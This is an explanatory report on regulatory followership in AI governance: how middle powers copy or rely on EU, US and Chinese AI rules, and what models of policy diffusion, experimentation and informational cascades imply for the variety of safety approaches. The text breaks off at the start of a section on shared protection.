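# Does regulatory followership by middle powers narrow the range of AI safety approaches?

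## What is regulatory followership, and why do governments do it?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models, and people nearly everywhere use them. A government with no such company on its territory still has to decide what rules should apply. It can write its own rules, copy those of a large regulator such as the European Union, or do very little and count on the large regulator to make the models safe for everyone.

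Regulatory followership is when a government copies a large regulator's rules or relies on its decisions because of who the regulator is, without independently assessing their merits. For example, a government might adopt a rule because it is the EU's, or accept a decision because it is Washington's.

People disagree about how regulatory followership affects AI safety. If most countries use the same rules, any mistake in them is repeated in all of those countries, and nobody learns how different rules would have performed. But when every country writes its own, a developer can move work to wherever the rules are weakest, and one country may not accept another's safety tests. Both concerns can be right about different parts of a regulatory system, so the effect depends on which part a government has copied.

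### Who leads and who follows

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, list the usual tests: material and military capability, regional influence, behaviour in multilateral institutions, and whether the state calls itself a middle power. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) applies it to advanced economies that have some niche or source of leverage between the great AI powers, and offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues think wealth is the wrong test because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample.

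Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power by its position in AI. A middle power hosts no developer of frontier models, so it cannot regulate how they are made, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some say over how companies deploy them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, where "general-purpose" means that it can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build it into their products. To decide which countries host a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law. Outside estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold, so France and Canada count as middle powers, along with the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. One large enough training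 run in Paris would change France's status, which is slightly odd but sensible, because it would also change what French regulators could do.

The EU is also a middle power by this test, and Schwab and colleagues include it as their twentieth jurisdiction. In the rest of this report, however, the EU counts as a lead regulator, meaning a jurisdiction whose rules others copy or adapt to. The other main lead regulators are the United States (including California) and China.

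The main EU law on AI that other governments could copy is the AI Act of 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly without any national legislation. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and regulates most other AI lightly. The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

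The other two lead regulators are harder to follow as a package. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes Chinese policy as consistent since 2017, with strong state control over private firms that serve the state's objectives. According to CERRE, US federal policy shifted significantly under the 2025 AI Action Plan, from a more market-driven approach towards state influence, so a government that copied the US approach in 2024 would have been following an outdated version a year later.

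### Five routes by which rules travel

*Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines policy diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own choice. Diffusion is broader than followership because it includes governments that do their own assessment, such as one that studies a foreign law, finds that it reduced accidents and passes the same law. The paper's four mechanisms of diffusion (coercion, competition, learning and emulation) were meant to explain the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. For AI rules, a slightly different list is more useful: market access, imitation, pressure, learning, and reliance on another state's law.

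Market access matters because a company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's rules. Its home government then has a reason to match them, so that exporters have to comply with only one set of rules. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought EU-style AI laws particularly likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU. Exporters may also lobby for alignment, because a firm that already meets the EU standard loses little if its own country adopts it, while domestic rivals that don't meet it lose more. If governments follow the EU for market access, adoption should rise with exports to the EU, exporters should lobby for alignment, and the laws should match the EU text most closely on the requirements a product must meet to be sold there.

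This differs somewhat from competition as Simmons and colleagues use the word, which is between rivals of similar standing who watch each other. For example, developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. A country that loosens its AI rules because a neighbour did, to stop data centres from leaving, is reacting to the neighbour and may be paying no attention to Brussels or Washington.

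In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguish learning, in which a government looks at a policy and its consequences, from imitation, in which it looks at the government that adopted the policy, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. They tested the distinction on anti-smoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They treated it as imitation if a city became more likely to pass a restriction after its nearest bigger neighbour had passed one. They found this effect, though it was shorter-lived than those of the other mechanisms, and smaller cities imitated more and learned less than larger ones.

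Cities inside one federation are a loose guide to sovereign states, but the finding about size carries over easily. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists can save a lot of time by starting from another government's text, but the same shortage of staff makes the resulting rules harder to apply. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to implement the Act's provisions on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who worry that copied EU rules will fit badly with local norms, economies and enforcement capacity. Imitation would therefore look like a law that arrives soon after a prominent regulator's, whose sponsors mention that regulator's prestige but never its results, and that assigns work to agencies without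 the staff to do it.

Pressure works through trade or security ties. Simmons and colleagues say that to demonstrate it, a researcher has to name the government applying it, show that this government wanted the policy, and trace the channel. The countries most dependent on that government should also be the most likely to give way. A recent case of US pressure on the EU shows the first steps clearly. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that after the EU proposed pausing implementation of the AI Act, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposal did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. Middle powers can also be pressed through their need for chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to the best systems. AI Frontiers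 notes that they get these only as far as the great powers' trade and foreign policies allow.

It can be hard to tell whether a government was pressured into a policy or consented to it. Simmons and colleagues cite Vreeland's argument that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want outsiders to impose the conditions. A powerful country can also influence others without threatening them, by settling on a standard that everyone else then finds it easiest to join. Simmons and colleagues give the example of the Basel Accord in financial regulation.

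Learning should be the easiest mechanism to detect, because governments would adopt a law only after seeing that it had worked abroad. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up a volume of studies, concluded that textbook learning requires more information than governments can get, and found strong support for competition and emulation instead. Governments also learn selectively. Lee and Strang, whose work Simmons and colleagues introduce, studied rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s. Those governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

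Governments have had little evidence to learn from when copying AI laws. Much of the AI Act's implementation was still unfinished in August 2025, when *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum 2025) assessed its prospects abroad. A government that had copied the Act by then might have learned from the drafting debates or from experience with EU privacy law, but it could not have known how the Act performed. This lack of evidence also limits research. Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of whether city smoking laws succeeded, so they used how widely other cities in the state had adopted them. They justified this by noting that cities rarely repealed the laws and that health studies showed they worked. Researchers can't yet justify the same measure for AI laws, because they have no comparable evidence that the laws last or work.

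A government can also rely on foreign regulation without copying its text. In the formal version, called regulatory reliance, one authority uses all or part of another's assessment in making its own decision. In the informal version, the government makes no decision because it expects the foreign law to be enough. Shipan and Volden similarly expected cities to be less likely to pass a smoking law once a state law covered them. But a state law protects people in the state's cities, while the AI Act reaches foreign companies only where someone uses their systems' output in the EU. A user in Nairobi therefore benefits only if the company chooses to treat Kenyans as it treats EU users.

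Reliance is also the hardest of these routes to observe, because a government that has decided to rely on the EU's rules looks the same as one that has never thought about AI. Schwab and colleagues partly address this by recording a "confirmed absence" only after they have searched a country's primary sources and checked the result with an outside expert. This is good evidence that the country has no rule, but it doesn't explain why. Better evidence of reliance would be a statute that accepts foreign certificates, or an agency's statement that it is holding off because of the EU's rules.

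Imitation and plain reliance are followership in the full sense. Adopting a rule for market access or under pressure mostly is too, because the government wants what comes with the rule and gives little weight to its merits. Learning is not followership in this sense. Some governments also avoid committing to any leader. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India delaying commitments, aligning selectively, and acting as go-betweens for rival regimes. A law that borrows some provisions from Brussels and others from Washington may result from a similar calculation.

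### Why similar laws do not prove copying

The sociologist Max Weber observed that when people on the street all put up umbrellas at the start of a shower, they are ordinarily reacting to the rain and not to each other. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes this passage in a discussion of what counts as diffusion. Legislatures that pass similar laws may likewise be reacting to a shared problem and not to each other. Simmons and colleagues account for this by taking independent choice as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims diffusion has to show that domestic politics and economics alone cannot predict when governments acted.

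Governments met the same AI products, from the same few companies, at about the same time, so their policies would have shared a good deal even if none had followed another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. It treats similar formats that cluster in time and place as only a hint of diffusion, because the officials who designed them faced similar administrative problems and had a limited vocabulary for describing an AI system. Similar wording can also come from a common source. Almada notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country whose law contains nearly the same words may have taken them from the AI Act or directly from the OECD.

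Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than general ideas are. Any government worried about AI might decide to sort uses by risk, but nothing about the technology singles out 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, and California's legislators chose one ten times higher. Another legislature that chose exactly 10²⁵ would very probably have been working from the EU text. An observer still couldn't tell from the match whether anyone had considered if the number was a good one, which is what distinguishes informed borrowing from followership.

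### The Brussels effect

Much of the writing on how AI rules spread concerns one version of the market-access route. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can regulate global markets on its own in fields from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, an article on Bradford's work, contrasts this with treaties, where governments agree on a rule, and with coercion, where one of them threatens sanctions. Under the Brussels effect companies adopt the rule for commercial reasons, and governments may come round later. Almada summarises Bradford's theory as five conditions:

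- The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
- The EU has the regulatory capacity to design its requirements and impose them.
- Those requirements are strict enough that a company which meets them will probably meet everyone else's.
- The target is inelastic, so that regulation does not much change demand for the product.
- The product is non-divisible: a company cannot simply make one version for the EU and another for everywhere else.

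Crum takes inelasticity to mean that producers cannot easily move their business out of the regulated market, while Almada applies it to demand.

The argument over AI has concentrated on divisibility, meaning whether a company can meet one market's rules without changing what it does in other markets. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt their data pipelines and storage, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. Christoph argued in 2026 that AI is different because a provider can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Having two tiers costs little because the provider has already paid to build the model. Iradukunda had argued the opposite in 2025 about the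 EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On this view, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs so much that companies which sign the code will follow it globally.

The two claims are more compatible than they first appear. A company can easily provide a document in one market and withhold it in another, but it can't easily limit a change made in training to one market. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, which safety requirements may eventually force companies to change. A middle power that counts on the Brussels effect might therefore get a somewhat safer model but never see the risk assessment that came with it in Europe.

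There is little evidence about what companies do. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the companies behind chatbots still use GDPR terms in their privacy policies, while only one, the French firm Mistral, explicitly referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The contrast is real, but companies are unlikely to describe safety testing in a privacy policy. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that non-EU companies which cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. But companies that cite a foreign law were probably careful already, so these figures can't show that the Act changed anything.

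"Brussels effect" has also become a loose phrase for almost any EU influence. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf separates four things that people use it for, in an article on the Act's prospects abroad (Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*):

- Extraterritorial application: the EU law itself imposes duties on companies elsewhere for effects inside the EU.
- Legislative emulation: another country's legislature adopts a significant part of the EU law.
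- Corporate adoption: companies choose to run their worldwide business on the EU rule. This is Bradford's own main meaning.
- International agreements and standards: the EU gets its policy into a treaty or a technical standard, and other countries then put that into national law.

Other writers call corporate adoption the *de facto* effect and adoption by legislatures the *de jure* effect. Emulation and putting a treaty into national law both require a middle power's legislature to act. Extraterritorial application and corporate adoption can happen even if its parliament has never debated AI, so a count of followers based on copied statutes will miss both.

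In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast *de facto* and *de jure* effects for parts of it. They expected companies to follow EU rules abroad for products such as medical devices and some worker-management systems, but less so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They gave four reasons other states might copy the law: its apparent quality, EU advocacy in international bodies, existing compliance by local companies, and trade terms that rewarded alignment. Engler was more skeptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). Crum notes that Engler expected companies to vary greatly in how far they could separate their EU operations from the rest.

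These forecasts are now out of date. The draft Act that Siegmann and Anderljung examined had no separate tier for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* has since reported few imitators, and cites one scholar's explanation that the Act is too much of a patchwork for foreign regulators who want a text they can adopt as it stands. In June 2026 the European Parliament also adopted a package of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendments mostly bought Brussels more time.

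### What can vary in an approach to AI safety

"Diversity of approaches" needs a precise definition, because a country might adopt the EU's compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which extra duties apply) but disagree with the EU about everything else. Approaches can differ in at least five ways.

| What can vary | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What the rule covers | The model itself, whatever anyone does with it; or particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis |
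| What triggers a duty | A compute threshold; a written description that the system matches; the setting of its use; the kind of content it produces; a decision by an authority to designate it |
| The legal instrument | Binding law with enforceable duties; or soft law, meaning guidance, codes and strategies that regulators may still press firms to follow |
| Who checks | The developer, an outside auditor or certifier, or a state testing body |
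| What follows a bad result | Nothing; a report to an authority; a fine; liability for harm; an order to withhold the model |

These choices constrain each other. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome, and each kind needs a different form of enforcement. A ban on models that can give real help towards a biological weapon requires somebody to test models before release, so a government that copies the ban without setting up a tester can't enforce it. A ban on a particular use needs someone to police conduct, while a ban on an outcome depends on incident reports and on liability afterwards.

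How similar or different policies are in wording is therefore a poor guide to how similar or different they are in practice. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the resources to follow through. The same could easily happen in AI policy. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that the rhetoric of national AI strategies is growing more alike, with research and innovation an increasingly common theme. But these strategies are soft law, so two countries can have identical ones without either carrying out any inspections. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found convergence on form and divergence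 on force. Companies have a similar gap between policy and practice. Euronews reports that only 12.4% of firms worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and that nearly half of those have not worked out how the review would happen.

Laws that are worded differently can also lead to the same practice. Almada warns of "regulatory monocultures", in which many forms of regulation rest on the same concepts and so may all be vulnerable to the same social or technological change. Checking could become uniform in a similar way if ten countries word their laws differently but all rely on the same test report, which a developer wrote for Brussels.

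## When does copying another country's rules lose useful information?

If ten countries adopt ten different AI rules, they can compare ten results instead of one, but some of them will have a worse rule in the meantime. Economists and political scientists have modelled this trade-off for decades, mostly with American states in mind. In their models, variety helps only when governments look at each other's results and act on them, and governments often have reasons not to.

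### States as laboratories

The argument for policy variety usually starts with a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and a licensed firm sued a man named Liebmann for operating without one. The Court sided with Liebmann, holding that a state can't save a law that infringes constitutional liberty by describing it as an experiment. According to the Encyclopedia of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, Justice Louis Brandeis dismissed the worry that the law fostered monopoly and wrote in dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", trying new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Advocates have since used his argument to defend state control of matters ranging from medical marijuana to jury procedure, according to Cai and Treisman's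 *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007).

Brandeis did not explain how one state's experiment would benefit the rest of the country. Callander and Harstad (2013) point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that an experiment that poses no risk to other states may also bring them no benefit.

Suppose five countries each need a rule against some AI harm, each possible approach has a 0.3 chance of working, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one country has a working rule is 0.3 if all five copy the same approach, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, if each tries a different one. Copying gives a 30% chance that all five rules work and a 70% chance that none does, while variety makes it more likely that some work and others don't. The expected number of countries with a working rule is 1.5 in both cases, so in this example variety changes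 only how the risk is spread.

The gain comes in a second round, if countries whose rules failed can see which rules worked and switch to them. All five then have a working rule 83% of the time, for an average of 4.2 countries with working rules. The five that copied each other still average 1.5, because if their shared rule fails, they have no other rule to switch to.

Most of this gain comes from the first few departures from the common rule. Two approaches give a 0.51 chance that at least one works, and three give 0.66, which is about two-thirds of the way from 0.3 to 0.83. Twenty middle powers would therefore not need twenty different AI laws, because a handful of closely watched exceptions would provide most of the gain.

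The example also favors variety by assuming that every approach is equally promising. A large regulator with hundreds of specialists may well write better rules than a small ministry. Suppose the leader's approach has a 0.5 chance of working and everyone else's has a 0.3 chance. If all five countries use the leader's approach, an average of 2.5 have working rules in the first round. If four of them write their own rules instead, the average falls to 1.7, but the chance that at least one country has a working rule rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Variety is still better if everyone can switch afterwards, but people in the four countries have weaker protection until then. How much that matters depends on how long the period lasts and how bad the harm is.

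It is an even bigger assumption that the laws are independent of each other. Five laws that rely on the same developer's test report, for example, count as only one approach here. Copying a law directly can also reproduce its clerical mistakes. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, repeats a well-known anecdote that ten other states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

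### Waiting for somebody else to try

Because the results of an experiment are useful to everyone, each government has a reason to let another go first. Callander and Harstad credit Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) with describing this free-riding problem and showing how it discourages office-seeking politicians from trying new policies. Strumpf extended the analysis to governments that react strategically to each other.

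In Strumpf's model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and a new one. The new policy's payoff has a lasting part and a random part that nobody can see separately, so a single trial is only a rough guide. If the lasting part is similar in both regions, a trial in one is informative for the other. Strumpf finds that independent regions generally experiment less than would be best for the two together, because neither counts the value of its results to its neighbour. A central government would count that value, but in the model it must impose the same policy everywhere. It experiments more than independent regions do when the regions are alike or when there are many of them.

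Middle powers have no central government over them that could correct free-riding on AI rules. Waiting looks more attractive to each of them when there are more of them and they are more alike, so a shortage of experiments isn't by itself evidence of followership. A government that delays its own AI law until it can see how the EU's works out is free-riding, but it intends to learn from the result. One that copies the EU's law before there are results gives up its own experiment without learning from anyone else's.

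Strumpf also found a case in which free-riding produces variety. When there are several new policies to choose from, a region may prefer one its neighbour isn't trying, because it can learn about the neighbour's choice by watching. This seems to fit AI safety reasonably well, since many approaches are untried. For this to happen, governments would need to know in advance what others are about to try, and trust that they will see the results.

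In Strumpf's model, political ambition can make regions experiment more or less. They experiment more if voters reward the politician whose experiment turns out best. They experiment less if voters reward whoever has the best current results, with or without an experiment, because the familiar policy is safer in the short run.

Evidence from climate policy suggests that the free-riding account may be too pessimistic. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) finds that countries' climate actions are positively correlated over time, whereas simple free-riding would lead some countries to do less as others do more. Melnick's explanation is that countries learn from one another's efforts whether green policies work and pay. Countries could learn from one another's AI rules in a similar way, though governments can measure emissions far more easily than the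 safety of an AI system.

### Following the crowd

Copying can also waste information that governments already have. A ministry that studies a proposed AI rule will form a view of whether the rule suits its country. If the ministry sets that view aside because a dozen other countries have already adopted the rule, nobody else learns what it concluded.

Two papers from 1992 explain how rational people can lose useful information by copying each other. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, considers people who decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. It is rational for them to consider those choices, because the others may know something they don't. But they end up copying others instead of using their own information, and the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change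 in Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has seen earlier choices does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose governments choose in turn between two policies, one of which is better. Each has private evidence that points to the better policy 70% of the time. Each sees earlier governments' choices but not their evidence, and follows its own evidence if the two policies seem equally likely to be better.

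The first government follows its own evidence. The second does too, because the first government's choice reveals only one piece of evidence, which doesn't outweigh its own. If the first two chose the same policy, the third can infer that both had evidence for it. Those two pieces of evidence outweigh its own, so it chooses the same policy whatever its own evidence is. Later governments can see that the third would have done this anyway, so they learn nothing from its choice and copy the policy for the same reason. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third and fourth governments are in the same position as the first and second were.

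The outcome depends on the first pair of governments to agree. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09; otherwise they disagree. The herd therefore settles on the wrong policy with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. Eleven governments that judged independently and then went with the majority would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. Adding governments makes the majority more reliable but doesn't help the herd, so a herd of fifty is about as reliable as a majority vote among five.

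For any single government, though, following the others is a good decision. If it relied on its own evidence, it would be wrong 30% of the time, and following roughly halves that. Telling small ministries to decide independently is therefore unlikely to change much, because the harm from following falls on other governments, which lose a piece of evidence.

Countries that copy a lead regulator are exactly as reliable as that regulator. On these numbers, the leader would have to be right about 92% of the time to match eleven independent governments that pooled their judgements, but only 70% of the time to be worth following for a government acting alone. A large regulator could quite easily fall between the two. Each country would then have good reason to follow it, even though together they would do better by judging independently and pooling the results.

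The one advantage of herds is that they can break up quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. In their model, the whole herd may rest on two pieces of evidence, so it doesn't take much to outweigh them. Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, give the examples of people taking up oat bran or red wine after a little new public information. But a government that has passed a statute, set up an agency and told companies how to comply will probably want much stronger evidence before it changes course.

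Information is lost in the example because governments see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. If each government published its assessment, the eleventh would have eleven pieces of evidence to weigh, and the loss would disappear even if they all then adopted the same rule. A country that studies the EU's rule, publishes its findings and adopts the rule gives other governments as much information as one that rejects it.

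### Can regulators share too much?

A result from the philosophy of science seems to be an argument against publishing everything. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates groups of researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment looks better, and only the new treatment produces fresh information. Researchers see their own results and those of connected colleagues.

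Zollman gives an example with four doctors, who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both doctors get slightly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic doctor's estimate drops to 0.46. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, and since using it produces no evidence about the new one, they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic doctor had not heard about the colleague's result, that doctor's estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and the trials would have continued.

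In larger simulations, too, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results were the quickest to reach a conclusion but the most likely to abandon the better treatment. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable.

Zollman built on a model by the economists Bala and Goyal in which a very large population always finds the right answer. When they added a "royal family" whose results everyone can see, the population could get it wrong, because one unlucky run by the royal family could mislead everybody. In Zollman's simulations, however, the harm came from the number of connections, and having one member at the centre made no difference by itself. A group with a single royal did better than a group in which everybody was connected to everybody. This suggests that Brussels's central position in AI regulation would not be harmful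 by itself.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that Zollman's effect disappeared in most of them. Zollman had assumed that the old option succeeds 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under 2% when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring, which was much slower. With 100 researchers, the ring found the better option in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

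Zollman's worry therefore applies to a narrow set of cases, with few inquirers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Unfortunately, AI regulation looks a lot like one of them. Perhaps a few dozen governments have the capacity to study AI rules closely, serious incidents are rare, and nobody knows whether one approach is much better than another. The worry is therefore harder to dismiss for regulators than for large sciences. But Rosenstock and colleagues stress that these models match real communities loosely at best. The loss of speed would also be hard to accept for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

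They also propose better solutions than withholding information, such as having some stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing an option after it starts to look worse, or requiring more data before anybody drops an option. Both preserve variety for a while and still let everyone use all the evidence. They also cite work by Holman and Bruner in which well-connected groups did better when some members wanted only to sway the others towards their own view. That finding should matter to any regulator that learns about AI mainly from the companies it regulates.

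Regulatory followership differs from Zollman's model, in which researchers choose their treatments freely and share the results. Countries that follow others share their choices, often without having any results to share. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models a closer case, in which people see evidence but also prefer to act like their neighbours. This preference generally makes the community worse at reaching an accurate consensus, though the outcome depends on who is connected to whom, and the group sometimes splits into lasting camps.

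### When countries try things that are too different

Policies can also vary too much. The cascade example has only two policies, but real policies differ in character as well as quality, and a successful rule is of little use to a country that would never accept it. Callander and Harstad's model accounts for this by placing the tastes of two countries at different points on a line. One country might want the state to approve AI products in advance, while the other would prefer to let people sue afterwards. Each country first picks a position on the line for its policy, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may or may not improve it. Once both have seen the results, each keeps its own policy or adopts the other's. The further a policy is from a country's taste, the more the country dislikes it.

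Two countries would do best together if each moved its policy somewhat towards the other's before experimenting, so that each could easily use the other's successes. Callander and Harstad find that when fairly similar countries act independently, each instead moves away from its neighbour, past the policy it would have chosen if it were alone. This makes its policy unattractive to copy, which forces the neighbour to experiment too. Both would be better off if they stuck to the policies they prefer, but neither can commit to doing so.

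Governments that write AI rules around their own courts, agencies and industries have no reason to consider whether anyone else could use them, so twenty governments may produce twenty experiments that are each useful to only one country. This can happen even if no ministry chooses an eccentric law to make a neighbouring country do its own research, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

Callander and Harstad's solution is to harmonise late. The countries experiment separately, and then a central authority picks one policy for all of them, choosing a successful one if there is one. This turns the experiments into a tournament. A country that doesn't try anything may have to live with its neighbour's failed policy, so it has more reason to experiment, and to try a policy that the authority might accept. But a country whose experiment succeeds may still lose its policy if another country's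 experiment also succeeds. With two countries, harmonisation strengthens the incentive to experiment only when experiments fail more often than they succeed.

The condition becomes stricter with more countries. Harmonising can be better only if the number of countries is below 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that an experiment succeeds. With the 0.3 chance used earlier, that means at most three countries. Five countries would always do better to stay independent, because at least one will probably succeed and the others can voluntarily copy what worked.

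This result assumes that countries gain nothing from having the same policy as their neighbours. When Callander and Harstad add such a benefit to the two-country version, harmonisation does better once the benefit is large enough. In AI regulation, this seems most likely for definitions, test formats and incident reports, which are worth more to each country when others use the same ones. It is less obvious for liability rules or decisions about which uses to ban.

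This does little to justify copying the EU's AI Act early. In Callander and Harstad's model, a central authority chooses the common rule after countries have experimented, based on their results. When middle powers copy a lead regulator's new law, the common rule comes first, and there is no particular mechanism for replacing it with a better rule from Kenya or South Korea. The model also has an alternative to harmonisation that needs no central authority, in which a country that copies a successful policy pays the country that developed it. With the right payment, independent governments in the model reach the best outcome, which harmonisation never does. An international fund for well-run regulatory trials would be a rough equivalent.

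### When variety is informative

All the gains from variety depend on governments learning from each other, and researchers have found such learning hard to demonstrate. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compare a model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which they learn only from their own. The two models produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that paid no attention to each other. Gilardi (2010) thinks their assessment of the evidence may be too pessimistic. A simulation by Adam supports the criticism and suggests that it is safer to look for governments that change a policy while the politics stay the same. The second round in the five-country example may therefore not happen, but four conditions make it more likely.

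Governments need outcomes they can compare. If one country counts every chatbot complaint as an incident and another counts only deaths, comparing their totals won't show whose rules work better. Countries therefore learn most when they use the same definitions and reporting forms but impose different duties. Even then, rare harms make it hard to tell which rule is better. Suppose ten countries average one serious incident each every twenty years under one rule, and ten others have a rule that halves the rate. Over five years the expected totals are 2.5 and 1.25, but by chance the countries with the better rule would record at least as many incidents as the others about 35% of the time. For catastrophic risks, governments would have to compare something more frequent, such as near misses or test results, and hope that it tracks the risk of catastrophe.

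The results also have to be public, including the failures, and officials have to be willing to read them. In two survey experiments with US municipal officials, *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* found that those who disliked a policy on ideological grounds were relatively unwilling to learn about other cities' experience with it. Emphasising that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it, could overcome this reluctance. But publishing results makes them easier to copy, which makes free-riding more attractive, and in Callander and Harstad's model a little less transparency is sometimes better for everyone. This is a weak argument for secrecy in AI because governments have so few results to copy.

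Countries can learn from each other's experiments only if they are similar enough for the results to carry over. Callander and Harstad cite Volden's finding that successful policies spread among US states that resemble each other, and in their own model very different countries learn nothing useful from each other's experiments. Nigeria, for example, may learn little from a trial of AI triage in Singapore's hospitals. Learning is also harder if a developer responds to one country's rule by changing its AI model everywhere, because no country is left without the change to serve as a comparison. Middle powers can therefore learn more from varying the rules on how people use AI, where the effects stay mostly local, than from varying those on how developers train it.

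Finally, the results of trying different rules are useful only if there is still time to change course. In Strumpf's model, an experiment in the last period has no informational value because no later decision can use its results. Experiments with AI rules could have a similar problem if models change so much that the results describe systems nobody uses any more. A review date in a country's AI law gives it a chance to act on its neighbours' results, but legal commitments can prevent this. For example, a country that has promised in a trade agreement to stay aligned with the EU may have to ignore those results.

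## When do differing national rules weaken safety?

Some AI risks cross borders, so Brandeis's assumption that a failed experiment hurts only the state that tries it does not hold for them. If one country lets a company release a model that helps people break into computer networks, the victims could be anywhere, and other countries can't fully protect themselves by regulating well at home. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that governments competing with each other may neglect safety. Together, these two problems make a strong case for common rules, but only against some risks.

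### Three kinds of shared protection

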